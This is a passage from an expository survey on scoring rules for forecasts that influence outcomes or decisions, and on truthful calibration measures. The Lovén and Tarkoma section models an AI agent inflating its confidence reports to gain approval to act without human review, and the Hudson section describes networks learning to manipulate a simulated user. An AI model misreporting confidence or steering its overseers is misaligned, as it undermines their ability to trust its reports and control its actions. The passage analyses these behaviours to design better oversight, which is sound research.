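For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, provided one knows a limit on how steep the reaction is. Their rules use exponential functions. One rule of this kind pays

e⁵⁰ᵖ(1.02 − p) if the event happens, and e⁵⁰ᵖ(0.02 − p) if it does not.

This rule would be strictly proper if forecasts had no influence on the outcome. In the painkiller example, the expected payment is e⁵⁰ᵖ(0.22 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 0.42. When that forecast is announced, the true probability is 0.41, so the error is only 0.01.

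The rule works because the reward for honesty grows very quickly as p rises, which outweighs the gain from influencing the outcome. But the penalty for the same misreport is then about 4,200 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 2/3 and only a few hundred for the same mistake near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI model trained on such a rule may be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2 than near 2/3.

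Their Theorem 6 shows that a better formula cannot avoid this. Any proper rule that guarantees a small error for all reactions up to a given steepness must penalize some misreports far more than others of the same size. For a fixed steepness, the ratio of the largest penalty to the smallest grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even within a middle range of probabilities such as 1/4 to 3/4.

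With three or more outcomes, even these extreme rules are not enough. For any limit on steepness, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the reaction is weak, this error is at least proportional to the reaction's strength.

### What the ways out give up

These impossibility results assume that each forecast is scored on a single outcome. If the same forecast has at least two independent outcomes, Boeken and colleagues show how to charge the forecaster only for inaccuracy. With two patients who hear the same number, their formula for Brier's rule reduces to

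(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

where each y is 1 if that patient gets relief and 0 if not. The expected value of this penalty is (p − f(p))². In the painkiller example, it is zero at 0.4 and positive everywhere else, so the adviser announces the truth. The method works for more than two outcomes as well, but it needs an accurate forecast to exist and separate outcomes that arise under the same conditions. A painkiller has many users, but a particular election happens only once. If there are several accurate forecasts, the penalty is zero for all of them, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one but must still choose.

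Another remedy is to forecast what will happen under each of several conditions. The Covid forecaster can say that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it, and both statements will be true whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can influence which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when, once the condition is known, the forecast has no further bearing on the outcome. Projections of global temperature under different levels of air pollution work this way. Conditional forecasts do not tell people which condition will occur, and paying forecasters for accuracy raises new problems when people use the forecast to decide what to do.

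A forecaster can also predict what would happen if nobody read his forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI oracles, which are systems that only make predictions, used such methods to try to remove the influence of forecasts altogether. To score these predictions, one can withhold some forecasts at random and pay the forecaster only for those. He then has no reason to influence readers, because he earns nothing from forecasts that people read.

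This suits warnings, because officials want to know whether a Covid wave will come if they do nothing. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen now that the forecast is public. If 30% of patients who hear no forecast get relief from the painkiller, the adviser will announce 0.3, but the true probability for those who hear it will be 0.35. Scoring also requires that some forecasts go unread, which may mean letting a preventable disaster happen. Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem more simply by looking only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. Such forecasts leave officials less time to act.

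Finally, one can train a forecaster to match the outcomes that followed his previous forecast, without rewarding him for influencing them. In the painkiller example, if he first announces 0%, he sees relief in 20% of cases and announces 20%. He then sees 30% and announces that, followed by 35% and 37.5%, and so on toward 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. A prediction market can also produce such forecasts if each trader is too small to move the price much.

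The procedure works only if the situation repeats and people react the same way each time, and it can fail if they react too strongly. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, though smaller adjustments would take him to 0.5. The procedure also requires a forecaster who does not plan ahead. In the painkiller example, a forecaster who planned ahead would see that he could earn more by announcing 0.

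Oesterheld and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a forecaster does not choose among accurate forecasts to serve any goal. Its starting forecast determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts at 50% will see slightly fewer runs than it predicted and adjust its forecasts down toward 10%. If it starts at 70%, it will see slightly more runs than predicted and end up near 90%.

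## Can an adviser be rewarded for honesty when the report decides what is done?

A Covid forecast can prove wrong because officials act on it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying what would happen under each possible policy, which is also what officials want to know when choosing one. But officials see only the outcome of the policy they choose, so the other forecasts go untested. A forecaster paid for accuracy then has a reason to steer officials toward the policy whose results he can predict best, even if he has no other stake in their choice.

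### Talking down the better project

Suppose a company can run project A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or project B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. It asks an expert for both probabilities, runs the project with the higher one, and penalizes him by the Brier score of his forecast for that project. If he is honest, the company runs A and his expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If he says that A has no chance but reports B's probability honestly, the company runs B and his expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

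The lie about A doesn't reduce the expert's reward, because nobody finds out how A would have done. The company's chance of success falls from 50% to 10%, but he will still look well calibrated in its records, since about one in ten of the projects it ran on his 10% forecasts will have succeeded.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best according to the report, no symmetric scoring rule can reliably reward honesty, even about the option she takes. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike. Brier's rule, for example, gives the same expected penalty for an honest forecast of 10% as for one of 90%, so it rewards a predictable failure as much as a predictable success.

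A rule that favours success can solve this part of the problem. If the company adds a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier penalty, an honest expert who gives the chosen project a probability of q expects q − q(1 − q) = q². He expects 0.25 if the company runs A and 0.01 if it runs B, so he wants it to run the better project. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends this rule to any number of outcomes. If the company values the actual outcome at u, and the expert's report implied an expected value of U, it pays him 2Uu − U². Values must not be negative, or a larger U² could mean a worse project. The company therefore has to say how much each outcome is worth to it, which may be difficult.

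The expert still has no reason to be honest about B. If he reports 0.3 for B, the company runs A anyway and can pay him the same. When the company runs A, his expected payment depends on his report and his beliefs about A, not on his beliefs about B. Two experts who agree about A but disagree about B therefore face the same incentives, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report his own figure for B.

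### Giving every project a chance

To test the forecast for B, the company must sometimes run B. Suppose it runs the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. It then divides the expert's penalty by the probability it gave to the project it ran. A penalty on the project with the lower forecast is therefore multiplied by ten but applies only one time in ten. The expert's expected penalty is the sum of the ordinary expected penalties on both projects, whichever one he gives the higher forecast. If he reports honestly, his expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting 0 for A would raise A's part to 0.5 and the total to 0.59.

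Chen and Kash's theorem covers every rule of this kind. Let P list the probability of each outcome under each action, and let Dᵢ(P) be the chance that the decision-maker takes action i after hearing P. A scoring rule is proper for D exactly when it pays

G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′ᵢₒ(P)/Dᵢ(P)

if she takes action i and outcome o follows. G is a convex function equal to an honest expert's expected score. G′ is its slope, with one entry for each action and outcome, and G′(P)·P adds up these entries after multiplying each by its probability in P. The entries for an action with no chance must be zero. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, so G cannot have flat stretches. But if she would never take some action over a range of forecasts for it, G is flat over that range. Strict honesty therefore requires every action to have some chance, apart from isolated exceptions such as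 a project that the expert gives a probability of exactly zero.

Running B at random one time in ten lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 46%. Running it one time in a thousand would lower the chance by only 0.04 percentage points, but a penalty on B would then be multiplied by a thousand, and the expert might be unable to pay it or unwilling to take the risk.

In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the company avoids such large penalties by choosing each project with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. Whichever project is chosen, an honest expert gains 0.94 if it succeeds and loses 0.26 if it fails. But the company runs B one time in six, which lowers the overall chance of success to 43%.

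For some decisions, even a tiny chance of taking the wrong action is too much. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often cannot commit to taking a very bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. A machine-learning system trained with such randomization would also need enormous amounts of data if some of the probabilities were tiny.

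### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes instead that two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is his own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. The decision-maker takes the most favourable forecast she received for each option, then chooses the option that looks best.

If two forecasters are both honest about A and B, the company runs A and both score zero. If one reports 0 for A, the company still runs A, because it relies on the other's 0.5. The liar's expected penalty is 0.5 and his rival's is 0.25, so he loses by 0.25. If both report 0 for A, the company runs B, and both again score zero. But either could then win by 0.25 by reporting 0.5 for A, which would lead the company to run A. Neither gains from steering the company to a predictable project, since this would help his rival just as much.

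Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would take if she knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action. With two forecasters, she can also average their forecasts if her preferences follow expected utility. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can give this guarantee, so the guarantee is unlikely to arise by accident.

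Forecasts for the actions the decision maker rejects may still be wrong. She can make honesty about some of them strictly worthwhile by randomising only among actions she would be willing to try if she knew the truth. She can also make honesty strictly worthwhile for every action, without randomising, by taking any action the forecasters disagree about. They then have no reason to disagree in equilibrium, but if they make even slight errors, she ends up taking an action chosen without regard to her preferences.

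The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, that they reach an equilibrium and that they care only about their scores. Competition removes their incentive to make outcomes predictable, but they may still have an interest in which option the company chooses. Suppose B's true probability were 0.4 and each forecaster earned 0.04 if the company ran B. Either could get B chosen by raising his forecast for it to just over 0.5, which would lower his score by only about 0.01 relative to his rival's.

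Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. In training, the networks could improve their scores by influencing a simulated user's choice. Those trained only for accuracy became very accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all actions, and the user's gains levelled off early. With zero-sum scores, the networks became more accurate across all actions, and the user's gains kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. These results show that the method can work in a simple setting, but they don't yet show that it works with real-world data.

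### Paying off a stake in the decision

Many experts do care what the decision-maker does. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but he is related to the owner of the hall. She doesn't need to randomise her decision, because everyone will see whether it rains whatever she decides.

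Suppose she hires the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the forecaster values the hiring at 0.04 in units of Brier's penalty. If he believes the probability is p but reports r, his expected penalty is (r − p)² higher than if he reported p. When he believes the probability is 0.35, reporting 0.5 raises his expected penalty by 0.0225, which is less than the 0.04 he gains from the hiring, so he reports 0.5. He does the same for any belief between 0.3 and 0.5.

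The mayor can restore honesty by deducting 0.04 from the forecaster's payment whenever she hires the hall. This cancels his benefit and leaves only the Brier penalty. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The forecaster doesn't have to know the mayor's cutoff in advance, as long as he can later check what she decided.

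He must also be willing to take part. A flat fee of 0.29 would cover his largest expected Brier penalty, 0.25, and the 0.04 deduction. He would then do at least as well by forecasting as by staying silent, even if he thought she would hire the hall without his advice. She could spend less by dropping the score and paying him 0.04 whenever she used the park. That would remove his reason to lie without giving him a reason to be honest. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision-maker's, unless she can require them to forecast.

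The mayor also has to know the size of the adviser's stake. If she deducted 0.03 instead of 0.04, the remaining 0.01 would lead him to report 0.5 whenever he believed the chance of rain was between 0.4 and 0.5. These misreports would do her little harm, because the two venues are almost equally good for her when the chance of rain is near 0.5. Boutilier proves bounds on both the misreport and the decision-maker's loss when she knows the stake only within some range.

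### When she cannot deduct the stake

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what a decision-maker should do if she can't change the adviser's reward. In their main case, an AI agent wants permission to act without human review and reports its confidence that the action will succeed. Its training has rewarded it both for accurate reports and for getting permission, and the overseer can't offset the reward for permission with a penalty. She can choose only an approval rule q, where q(r) is the probability that she approves after a report of r.

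If the true probability of success is p, the agent chooses r to maximise

γq(r) − βD(p, r),

where γ is the value of approval to the agent, β is the weight on accuracy, and D(p, r) is the expected accuracy lost by reporting r instead of p. Under Brier's rule, D is (r − p)². Only the ratio γ/β matters, which is the value of approval in units of accuracy. Let it be 0.04. The overseer gains 1 if an approved action succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and gets zero if she withholds approval. Her break-even probability is therefore 0.5, and she wants to approve exactly the actions above it.

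An affine rule has a straight-line graph, as q(r) = r does. Under q(r) = r, the agent does best by adding 0.02 to its true probability (unless that would take the report above 1). The overseer could subtract 0.02 and recover the truth, but her decisions would be poor. For example, if an action had a 30% chance of success, she would approve it 32% of the time. If all values of p were equally likely, she would gain about 0.17 on average, compared with 0.25 if she approved exactly the right actions.

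The overseer cannot sort actions perfectly if the chance of approval is an affine (straight-line) function of the reported probability. To reject every action with a probability below 0.5, she must give every report below 0.5 no chance of approval, because otherwise an agent with that true probability could get approval by being honest. But a straight line that is zero up to 0.5 is zero everywhere, so she would approve nothing. Lovén and Tarkoma show that another rule does sort actions perfectly, so the best rule is never affine.

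The best rule also makes some false reports worthwhile. Within this setup, only a rule that ignores the report keeps every report truthful, and such a rule cannot sort actions. Under Brier's rule, a small lie barely lowers the agent's expected score, so the agent gains by exaggerating a little even if this raises the chance of approval only slightly. A penalty proportional to the size of the lie could deter this, and Lovén and Tarkoma note that it can work for a marketplace operator who misstates bids. But applying it here would require comparing the report with the agent's p, which nobody can observe.

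### The reserve report

The rule that sorts perfectly sets the bar above the break-even probability to allow for the exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma define the reserve report r₀ as the report at which an agent exactly at break-even would lose as much accuracy as approval is worth. Under Brier's rule this means

(r₀ − 0.5)² = 0.04, so r₀ = 0.7.

The overseer approves every report of 0.7 or more and no others.

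| True probability | Cost of reporting 0.7 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1600 | 0.30 | Reject |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.45 | Reject |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | Approve |

An agent with a true probability of 0.6 gives up 0.01 to gain 0.04, so it reports 0.7. At 0.45, reporting 0.7 would lose the agent more than it gains from approval, so it tells the truth and the overseer rejects the action. At exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent. The overseer makes the right decision in every case, even though all agents with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 misreport them. If the overseer had taken reports at face value and set the approval threshold at 0.5, agents with probabilities as low as 0.3 would have won approval.

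The same method works for every strictly proper scoring rule, although the reserve changes. Under the logarithmic rule, a prize of 0.04 would give a reserve of about 0.64. The reserve doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are, unlike the reserve price in a standard auction, which depends on how the bidders' valuations are distributed.

The overseer needs to know how the agent trades off approval against accuracy. If approval were worth 0.09 and she kept the bar at 0.7, agents would clear it whenever their true estimate was at least 0.4. If it were worth only 0.01, she would turn away good actions with estimates between 0.5 and 0.6. She must also commit to the rule in advance, and the agent must choose the best of all possible reports. The design results cover a single decision with two possible outcomes. The model scores the report the same way whether or not she approves, so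 someone has to observe whether the action succeeds even when she rejects it. This fits a request that goes on to human review better than a project that the company abandons.

Finally, approval must not be worth too much. If it were worth more than 0.25 in the example, even an agent at 0.5 would gain by claiming certainty, and no fixed bar would sort actions correctly. The overseer could then approve only reports of 1, and only some of the time. If approval were worth 0.5, approving half of those reports would put the cutoff back at 0.5, but she would reject half of the good actions. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best she can do without approving any bad actions, but they leave open whether approving some bad actions would be better.

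### How sharply approval must rise

A bar at 0.7 means that the overseer never approves a report of 0.699 and always approves one of 0.7. She may want approval to rise more gradually, but there is a limit. At any report between 0.5 and 0.7, she cannot approve with a probability above

(r − 0.5)²/0.04,

or else agents just below 0.5 would find it worthwhile to send that report. This allows at most 25% approval at 0.6 and about 90% at 0.69. But she must reach 100% at 0.7 to approve all the good actions. The final part of the climb must therefore be steep, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the rule needs a slope of at least 10 somewhere. In other words, one more percentage point of reported confidence must add ten percentage points to the chance of approval. A straight climb from 0% at 0.6 to 100% at 0.7 is just steep enough.

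The rule's climb must also end in a sharp corner at 0.7. If it levelled off smoothly, an agent could stop slightly short of 0.7 and give a more accurate report with almost the same chance of approval.

A rule with half the required slope, rising from 0% at 0.5 to 100% at 0.7, approves some actions it should reject and rejects some it should approve. An agent at 0.48 reports 0.58 and gets approval 40% of the time, while one at 0.55 reports 0.65 and gets it only 75% of the time. If all probabilities are equally likely, these errors reduce the overseer's gain by 0.0025 out of a possible 0.25. The loss is small because the errors affect only actions close to break-even. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, for the common scoring rules, her smallest possible loss is proportional to the cube of the shortfall in slope when that shortfall is small.

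Making approval less attractive reduces exaggeration but requires a steeper rule. If approval were worth 0.01, the reserve would fall to 0.6 and the required slope would rise to 20.

### Right decisions with wrong reports

In the earlier example of persuasion, the adviser never said anything false, but the treatment would fail for half of the patients who accepted it. Under the reserve rule, the agent exaggerates, yet the overseer makes the decisions she would make if she knew the truth. Truthful reports are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions.

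This is enough if the overseer uses the report only to decide whether to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with cases where the number itself matters, such as when a clinician reads it as a triage score, an analyst averages it with other forecasts, or an insurer uses it to set a premium. The reserve rule merges all beliefs from 0.5 to 0.7 into a single report of 0.7. If true probabilities are evenly spread, actions with that report succeed only 60% of the time. Subtracting 0.1 would correct the average, but nobody could tell which of these actions had a 52% chance and which had 68%. The rule therefore hurts any other reader whose threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

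Outcomes would eventually reveal the exaggeration, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size, so detecting an exaggeration of 0.1 takes on the order of a hundred outcomes. An overseer who could threaten to withdraw approval in future might get more honest reports, although Lovén and Tarkoma do not model this.

If she could charge the agent 0.04 for each approval, as the mayor charged the forecaster, she could set the approval threshold at 0.5 and get truthful reports. She would approve the same actions as before, so only the other readers would gain.

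## Can a test of calibration be fair to honest forecasters and useful to decision-makers?

The overseer who relied on an agent's confidence reports could detect exaggeration only by comparing many reports with what happened. People often judge forecasters in this way, by a whole record. A calibration measure turns the record into one number, an error, which should be low if the forecasts are calibrated. Once a forecaster's reputation depends on that number, he has a reason to choose his forecasts with it in mind. Someone designing a calibration measure might want it to be:

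- Complete: the error of calibrated forecasts approaches zero as the record grows. (This is unrelated to full disclosure.)
- Sound: the error of miscalibrated forecasts stays above some positive level, however long the record.
- Truthful: a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot expect a lower error by reporting anything else.
- Continuous: a tiny change in the forecasts changes the error only slightly.
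- Decision-theoretic: a low error guarantees that people who acted on the forecasts have little to regret.

No calibration measure has all five properties, because a complete measure cannot be both continuous and decision-theoretic. A complete and sound measure also cannot be exactly truthful if the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

### How to look calibrated by saying 50%

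The best-known measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which groups the T forecasts in a record by their value. If the forecaster reported p on nₚ occasions, and the event happened on a fraction fₚ of them, then

ECE = Σₚ (nₚ/T) |fₚ − p|.

For example, suppose it rained on 39 of the 60 days for which he forecast 70%, and on 10 of the 40 days for which he forecast 20%. The frequencies are 65% and 25%, each 5 percentage points away from the forecast, so the ECE is 0.05.

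Suppose a forecaster faces three blocks of 100 days. In the first block, a fair coin decides each day whether the event happens. In the second it never happens, and in the third it always does. The forecaster knows all this, so if he is honest, he says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. But the number of heads in the first block differs from 50 by about 4 on average, which gives him an expected ECE of 0.013.

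A strategic forecaster also says 50% throughout the first block. If the event happened 56 times, he keeps saying 50% for 12 days of the second block, although he knows the event won't happen. His 112 forecasts of 50% then include 56 events, and his ECE is zero. If the event happened only 44 times, he says 50% on 12 days of the third block instead. The later blocks are long enough to correct any imbalance, so he always gets a perfect score.

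*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives this version of an example from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024). The earlier paper introduced truthfulness as a requirement on calibration measures and found that all existing complete and sound measures were far from meeting it. For some sequences of events, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's total error stays at zero or below a constant.

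Brier's rule would penalize the strategic forecaster, because each forecast of 50% for a certain outcome adds 0.25 to his total. But the rule is not complete, because a forecaster who honestly says 50% about a fair coin also has an average penalty of 0.25, however long the test runs. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) divide the Brier score into a calibration score and a refinement score, which measures how much outcomes vary among occasions with the same forecast. They argue that Brier scores are the right test of expertise, since a forecaster can always make his calibration score arbitrarily small. This is good advice for choosing between forecasters, but a reader can't determine from a Brier score alone whether to take a forecast of 50% at face value.

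### When all the forecasts come first

The strategic forecaster needed to see the coin tosses before correcting for them. In the batch setting, he must submit all his forecasts before seeing any outcomes, but ECE can still reward him for hiding what he knows. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show this in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* with true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a doctor knows such a probability of cancer for each of 100 patients. If she reports them exactly, almost every forecast is in a group of its own, where the frequency is 0 or 1 and so at least 1/3 away from her forecast. If she says 50% for everyone, there is only one group, and its frequency will be close to 50%.

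Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this incentive, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For each cut between 0 and 1, it divides the forecasts into two bins, those below the cut and the rest. In each bin, it adds up the forecasts, subtracts the number of events and squares the difference. It adds the two squares, divides by T², and averages the result over all cuts.

| Forecasts for the 100 patients | Expected ECE | Expected ATB |
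|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.48 | 0.0024 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| 60% for everyone | 0.10 | 0.0125 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) ranks the doctor who says 60% for everyone above the doctor who reports truthfully, even though 60% is wrong on average, while averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) ranks the truthful doctor first.

The proof that ATB is truthful is short. Let the true probabilities be pₜ and the reports rₜ, and suppose that the outcomes are independent. For any given cut, the expected square in one bin is

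(Σ(rₜ − pₜ))² + Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ),

where both sums run over the forecasts in that bin. The second term is the variance of the number of events. When the two bins are added together, these variances always come to the same total, however the reports divide the patients. The first term is zero in both bins if the reports are honest, and it can't be negative, so no other reports do better. Some do as well, because a doctor who pools patients and reports the exact average of their true probabilities also makes the first term zero.

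ECE fails because each additional group adds sampling error, so a forecaster can reduce the total by merging groups. Splitting the patients differently doesn't change the total noise under ATB. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB is also complete, sound and continuous. According to Gokul and colleagues, Yuxuan Lu and others have since extended perfectly truthful measures to forecasts with more than two outcomes.

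### Why exact honesty fails one forecast at a time

The proof for ATB no longer works if the forecaster sees outcomes as he goes. Once he knows that the event has happened six times more often than he predicted, he can choose later reports to cancel the surplus. Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can avoid this problem entirely, even if the outcomes are independent.

Some calibration measures ignore the order of the forecasts. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an event happens on each of the first n days, and the event is certain on each of the next n. An honest forecaster says 50% on each of the first n days and 100% on each of the rest. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, the event never happens in the first half. The forecaster's record then contains n forecasts of 50%, none followed by the event, and looks badly miscalibrated.

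The strategic forecaster does the same as the honest one unless this happens, in which case he keeps saying 50% in the second half. The event then follows half of his 2n forecasts of 50%, as it should if the forecasts are calibrated. If n is large, a complete and sound measure gives his record a lower error than the honest forecaster's. Their records are identical in every other case, so the strategic forecaster has a lower expected error.

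The argument is longer for a measure that depends on the order of a record's entries. It uses two ways of generating a day's entry, and in both a fair coin decides whether the event happens. The first source always forecasts 50%, so its records are calibrated. The second forecasts 50% if the event doesn't happen and 100% if it does, so the event never follows a forecast of 50%. For long enough records, completeness and soundness imply that records from the second source have a higher expected error.

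Suppose we change a record from the first source into one from the second, one day at a time. After m steps, the first m entries come from the second source and the rest from the first. The expected error is higher at the end than at the beginning, so it must rise at some step m. That step makes a difference only if the event happens on day m, in which case it changes the forecast from 50% to 100%. The change raises the expected error on average over the possible earlier entries, so it must raise it for at least one sequence of them.

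Gokul and colleagues then construct a forecasting problem around that sequence. On earlier days where the sequence contains a forecast of 50%, a fair coin decides the outcome. The event is certain on earlier days where the sequence contains 100%, and on day m. After day m, fair coins decide every outcome. A strategic forecaster reports the true probability every day, except that he says 50% instead of 100% on day m if the earlier outcomes match the sequence exactly. The sequence has a positive chance of occurring, and the lie lowers his expected error when it does, so honesty isn't his best strategy.

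Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related results in two 2026 manuscripts. According to Gokul and colleagues, these results assume a stronger form of truthfulness, which must hold no matter how the outcomes depend on one another.

Gokul and colleagues also prove that the conflict remains even if completeness and soundness apply only to constant forecasts. Suppose an event has a 75% chance every day. Under any exactly truthful measure, the expected error of a forecaster who always says 50% is at most three times that of one who always says 75%. Brier's rule, which is exactly truthful, gives them average penalties of 0.25 and 0.1875. An exactly truthful measure therefore can't bring honest forecasters' error near zero as the record grows unless it does the same for some dishonest ones.

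### How much a tiny incentive matters

The lie in the proof pays only after one particular sequence of outcomes, which may be extremely rare. If a measure's expected errors for the two sources differ by Δ, Gokul and colleagues show that some forecaster can gain at least

2²⁻ᵀ Δ/T

by misreporting. If Δ is 0.2, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for 20 forecasts and 6 × 10⁻³³ for 100. These are minimum gains, and the gain under a particular measure can be much larger. The strategic forecaster with three blocks of days lowered his expected ECE by 0.013, and the doctor who said 50% for everyone lowered hers by 0.44.

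The minimum gain also depends on how rare the event is. The same argument works if the calibrated source always forecasts 1% and the event happens 1% of the time. The chance of 99 days in a row without the event is then 37%, so with 100 forecasts the minimum gain is 0.37 times the difference between the measure's expected errors for the two sources. A measure that keeps the gain tiny must therefore barely distinguish forecasts of 1% that are right from forecasts of 1% that should have been 0%. This isn't a serious loss here, because 100 forecasts are too few to reveal much about such a rare event.

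The theorem doesn't rule out measures that are almost truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues start from the smooth calibration error, which multiplies each day's difference between outcome and forecast by a weight from −1 to 1 and adds up the results. The weights depend on the forecasts, must be nearly equal for nearly equal forecasts, and are chosen to make the total as large as possible. Haghtalab and colleagues compute this error on a random subset of the days and average over all possible subsets. A forecaster can't reliably cancel six surplus events because he doesn't know which of them will count. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve.

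Gokul and colleagues get much closer to exact truthfulness by ignoring small errors. They divide the smooth calibration error by T, subtract a tolerance of T⁻ᵅ, where α is between 0 and ½, and count anything below zero as zero. An honest forecaster's error is then almost always zero, so he has almost nothing to gain by lying. For long enough records, the most he can gain is

¼ exp(−T¹⁻²ᵅ/32).

With α = ¼ and a million forecasts, the tolerance is about 0.03 and this formula gives less than 10⁻¹⁴. With 10,000 forecasts, the tolerance is 0.1 and the formula gives about 0.01, which is no longer negligible.

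An incentive of 10⁻¹⁴ is too small to matter, since any fee, concern for reputation or even the effort of working out the lie would outweigh it. The tolerance matters more, because a measure that barely rewards lying may not reward honesty either. With a million forecasts, someone who says 52% about fair coins will almost certainly get a measured error of zero, since his bias of 0.02 is within the tolerance. If he has even a small stake in what readers do, he will bias his forecasts as far as the tolerance allows.

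Gokul and colleagues also propose adding a small multiple of the Brier score, which guarantees that an honest forecaster's expected error is only a small percentage above the lowest possible. This penalizes saying 52%, but with a million forecasts and α = ¼, the penalty is only about 0.00001 a day. A tester who suspects that a forecaster has a stake would therefore do better to give the Brier score substantial weight, even though honest forecasters would then have errors well above zero.

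### Serving every decision-maker at once

A reader cares about calibration because she wants to act on the forecasts. Her regret is how much better she would have done by acting on the same forecast every day, using whichever single number turned out best. Perfectly calibrated forecasts leave no reader with positive regret. But readers have different aims, so a measure based on one reader's regret may not suit another. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with U-calibration, which measures the highest regret among all possible readers whose payoffs lie within fixed bounds. This makes the test itself neutral toward decisions, since a low error means low regret for every such reader.

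Each decision problem corresponds to a proper scoring rule, so U-calibration also measures the most a forecaster falls short of the best constant forecast under any bounded proper scoring rule. As with short reports, it is enough to check readers who act when the probability is above a threshold. The highest regret among a suitable set of these readers, which Kleinberg and colleagues call V-calibration, is always between half and all of the U-calibration error.

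Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a measure decision-theoretic if it is always at least some fixed fraction of the U-calibration error. They prove that no such measure can be both complete and continuous. Suppose a forecaster says 49% on 500 days when the event happens and 51% on 500 days when it doesn't. A reader who acts whenever the forecast is above 50% acts only on the days when the event doesn't happen. If acting gains her 0.5 when the event happens and loses her 0.5 when it doesn't, she ends up with −250, compared with zero if she had never acted. A decision-theoretic measure must therefore give this record a large error.

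If the forecaster had said 50% every day, each forecast would have changed by only one percentage point, but he would have been perfectly calibrated, and a complete measure would give him an error near zero. The same argument works for forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, or any closer pair, so an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can greatly change the error. This cannot happen with a continuous measure. The conflict arises because readers' actions change abruptly at a threshold, as officials' responses to a Covid forecast did.

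### When honesty leaves someone with large regrets

Qiao and Zhao use these jumps to show that a complete, decision-theoretic measure can also be far from truthful. Suppose the true probability starts at 50%. It rises by 0.05 percentage points after the first day if the event happens and falls by the same amount if it doesn't. Each later shift follows the same rule but is half the size of the one before. If the event happens on day 1, fails to happen on day 2 and happens on day 3, the probability goes from 50% to 50.05%, then 50.025%, then 50.0375%.

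Each shift is larger than all later shifts combined, so they can never fully reverse it. The final probability is higher than the probability on any day when the event happened, and lower than the probability on any day when it didn't. An honest forecaster reports the true probability every day. A reader whose threshold equals the final probability will refuse whenever the event happens and act whenever it doesn't. Over 1,000 days, her regret will be about 250. If the forecaster always says 50%, which is slightly false almost every day, the highest regret of any reader will average only about 13.

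This truthfulness gap grows in proportion to the number of forecasts, whereas the minimum gain in Gokul and colleagues' theorem shrinks exponentially. But no reader could know in advance that she had the unlucky threshold, because that threshold depends on every day's outcome. For any reader chosen beforehand, honest forecasts have the highest expected payoff. U-calibration penalizes honesty because it scores forecasts by their effect on the worst-off reader, who is picked after the outcomes are known.

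U-calibration also rewards hedging. Suppose an event has a 20% chance on each of 100 days and an 80% chance on each of another 100. An honest forecaster says 20% and 80%. A reader who acts only when the forecast is above 21% does not act on the 20% days, and if the event happens on 25 of them, she will regret not having acted every day. If the forecaster had said 40% and 60%, the reader would have acted every day and had no regret. Qiao and Zhao prove that this hedge reduces the expected U-calibration error almost to zero, while an honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of days.

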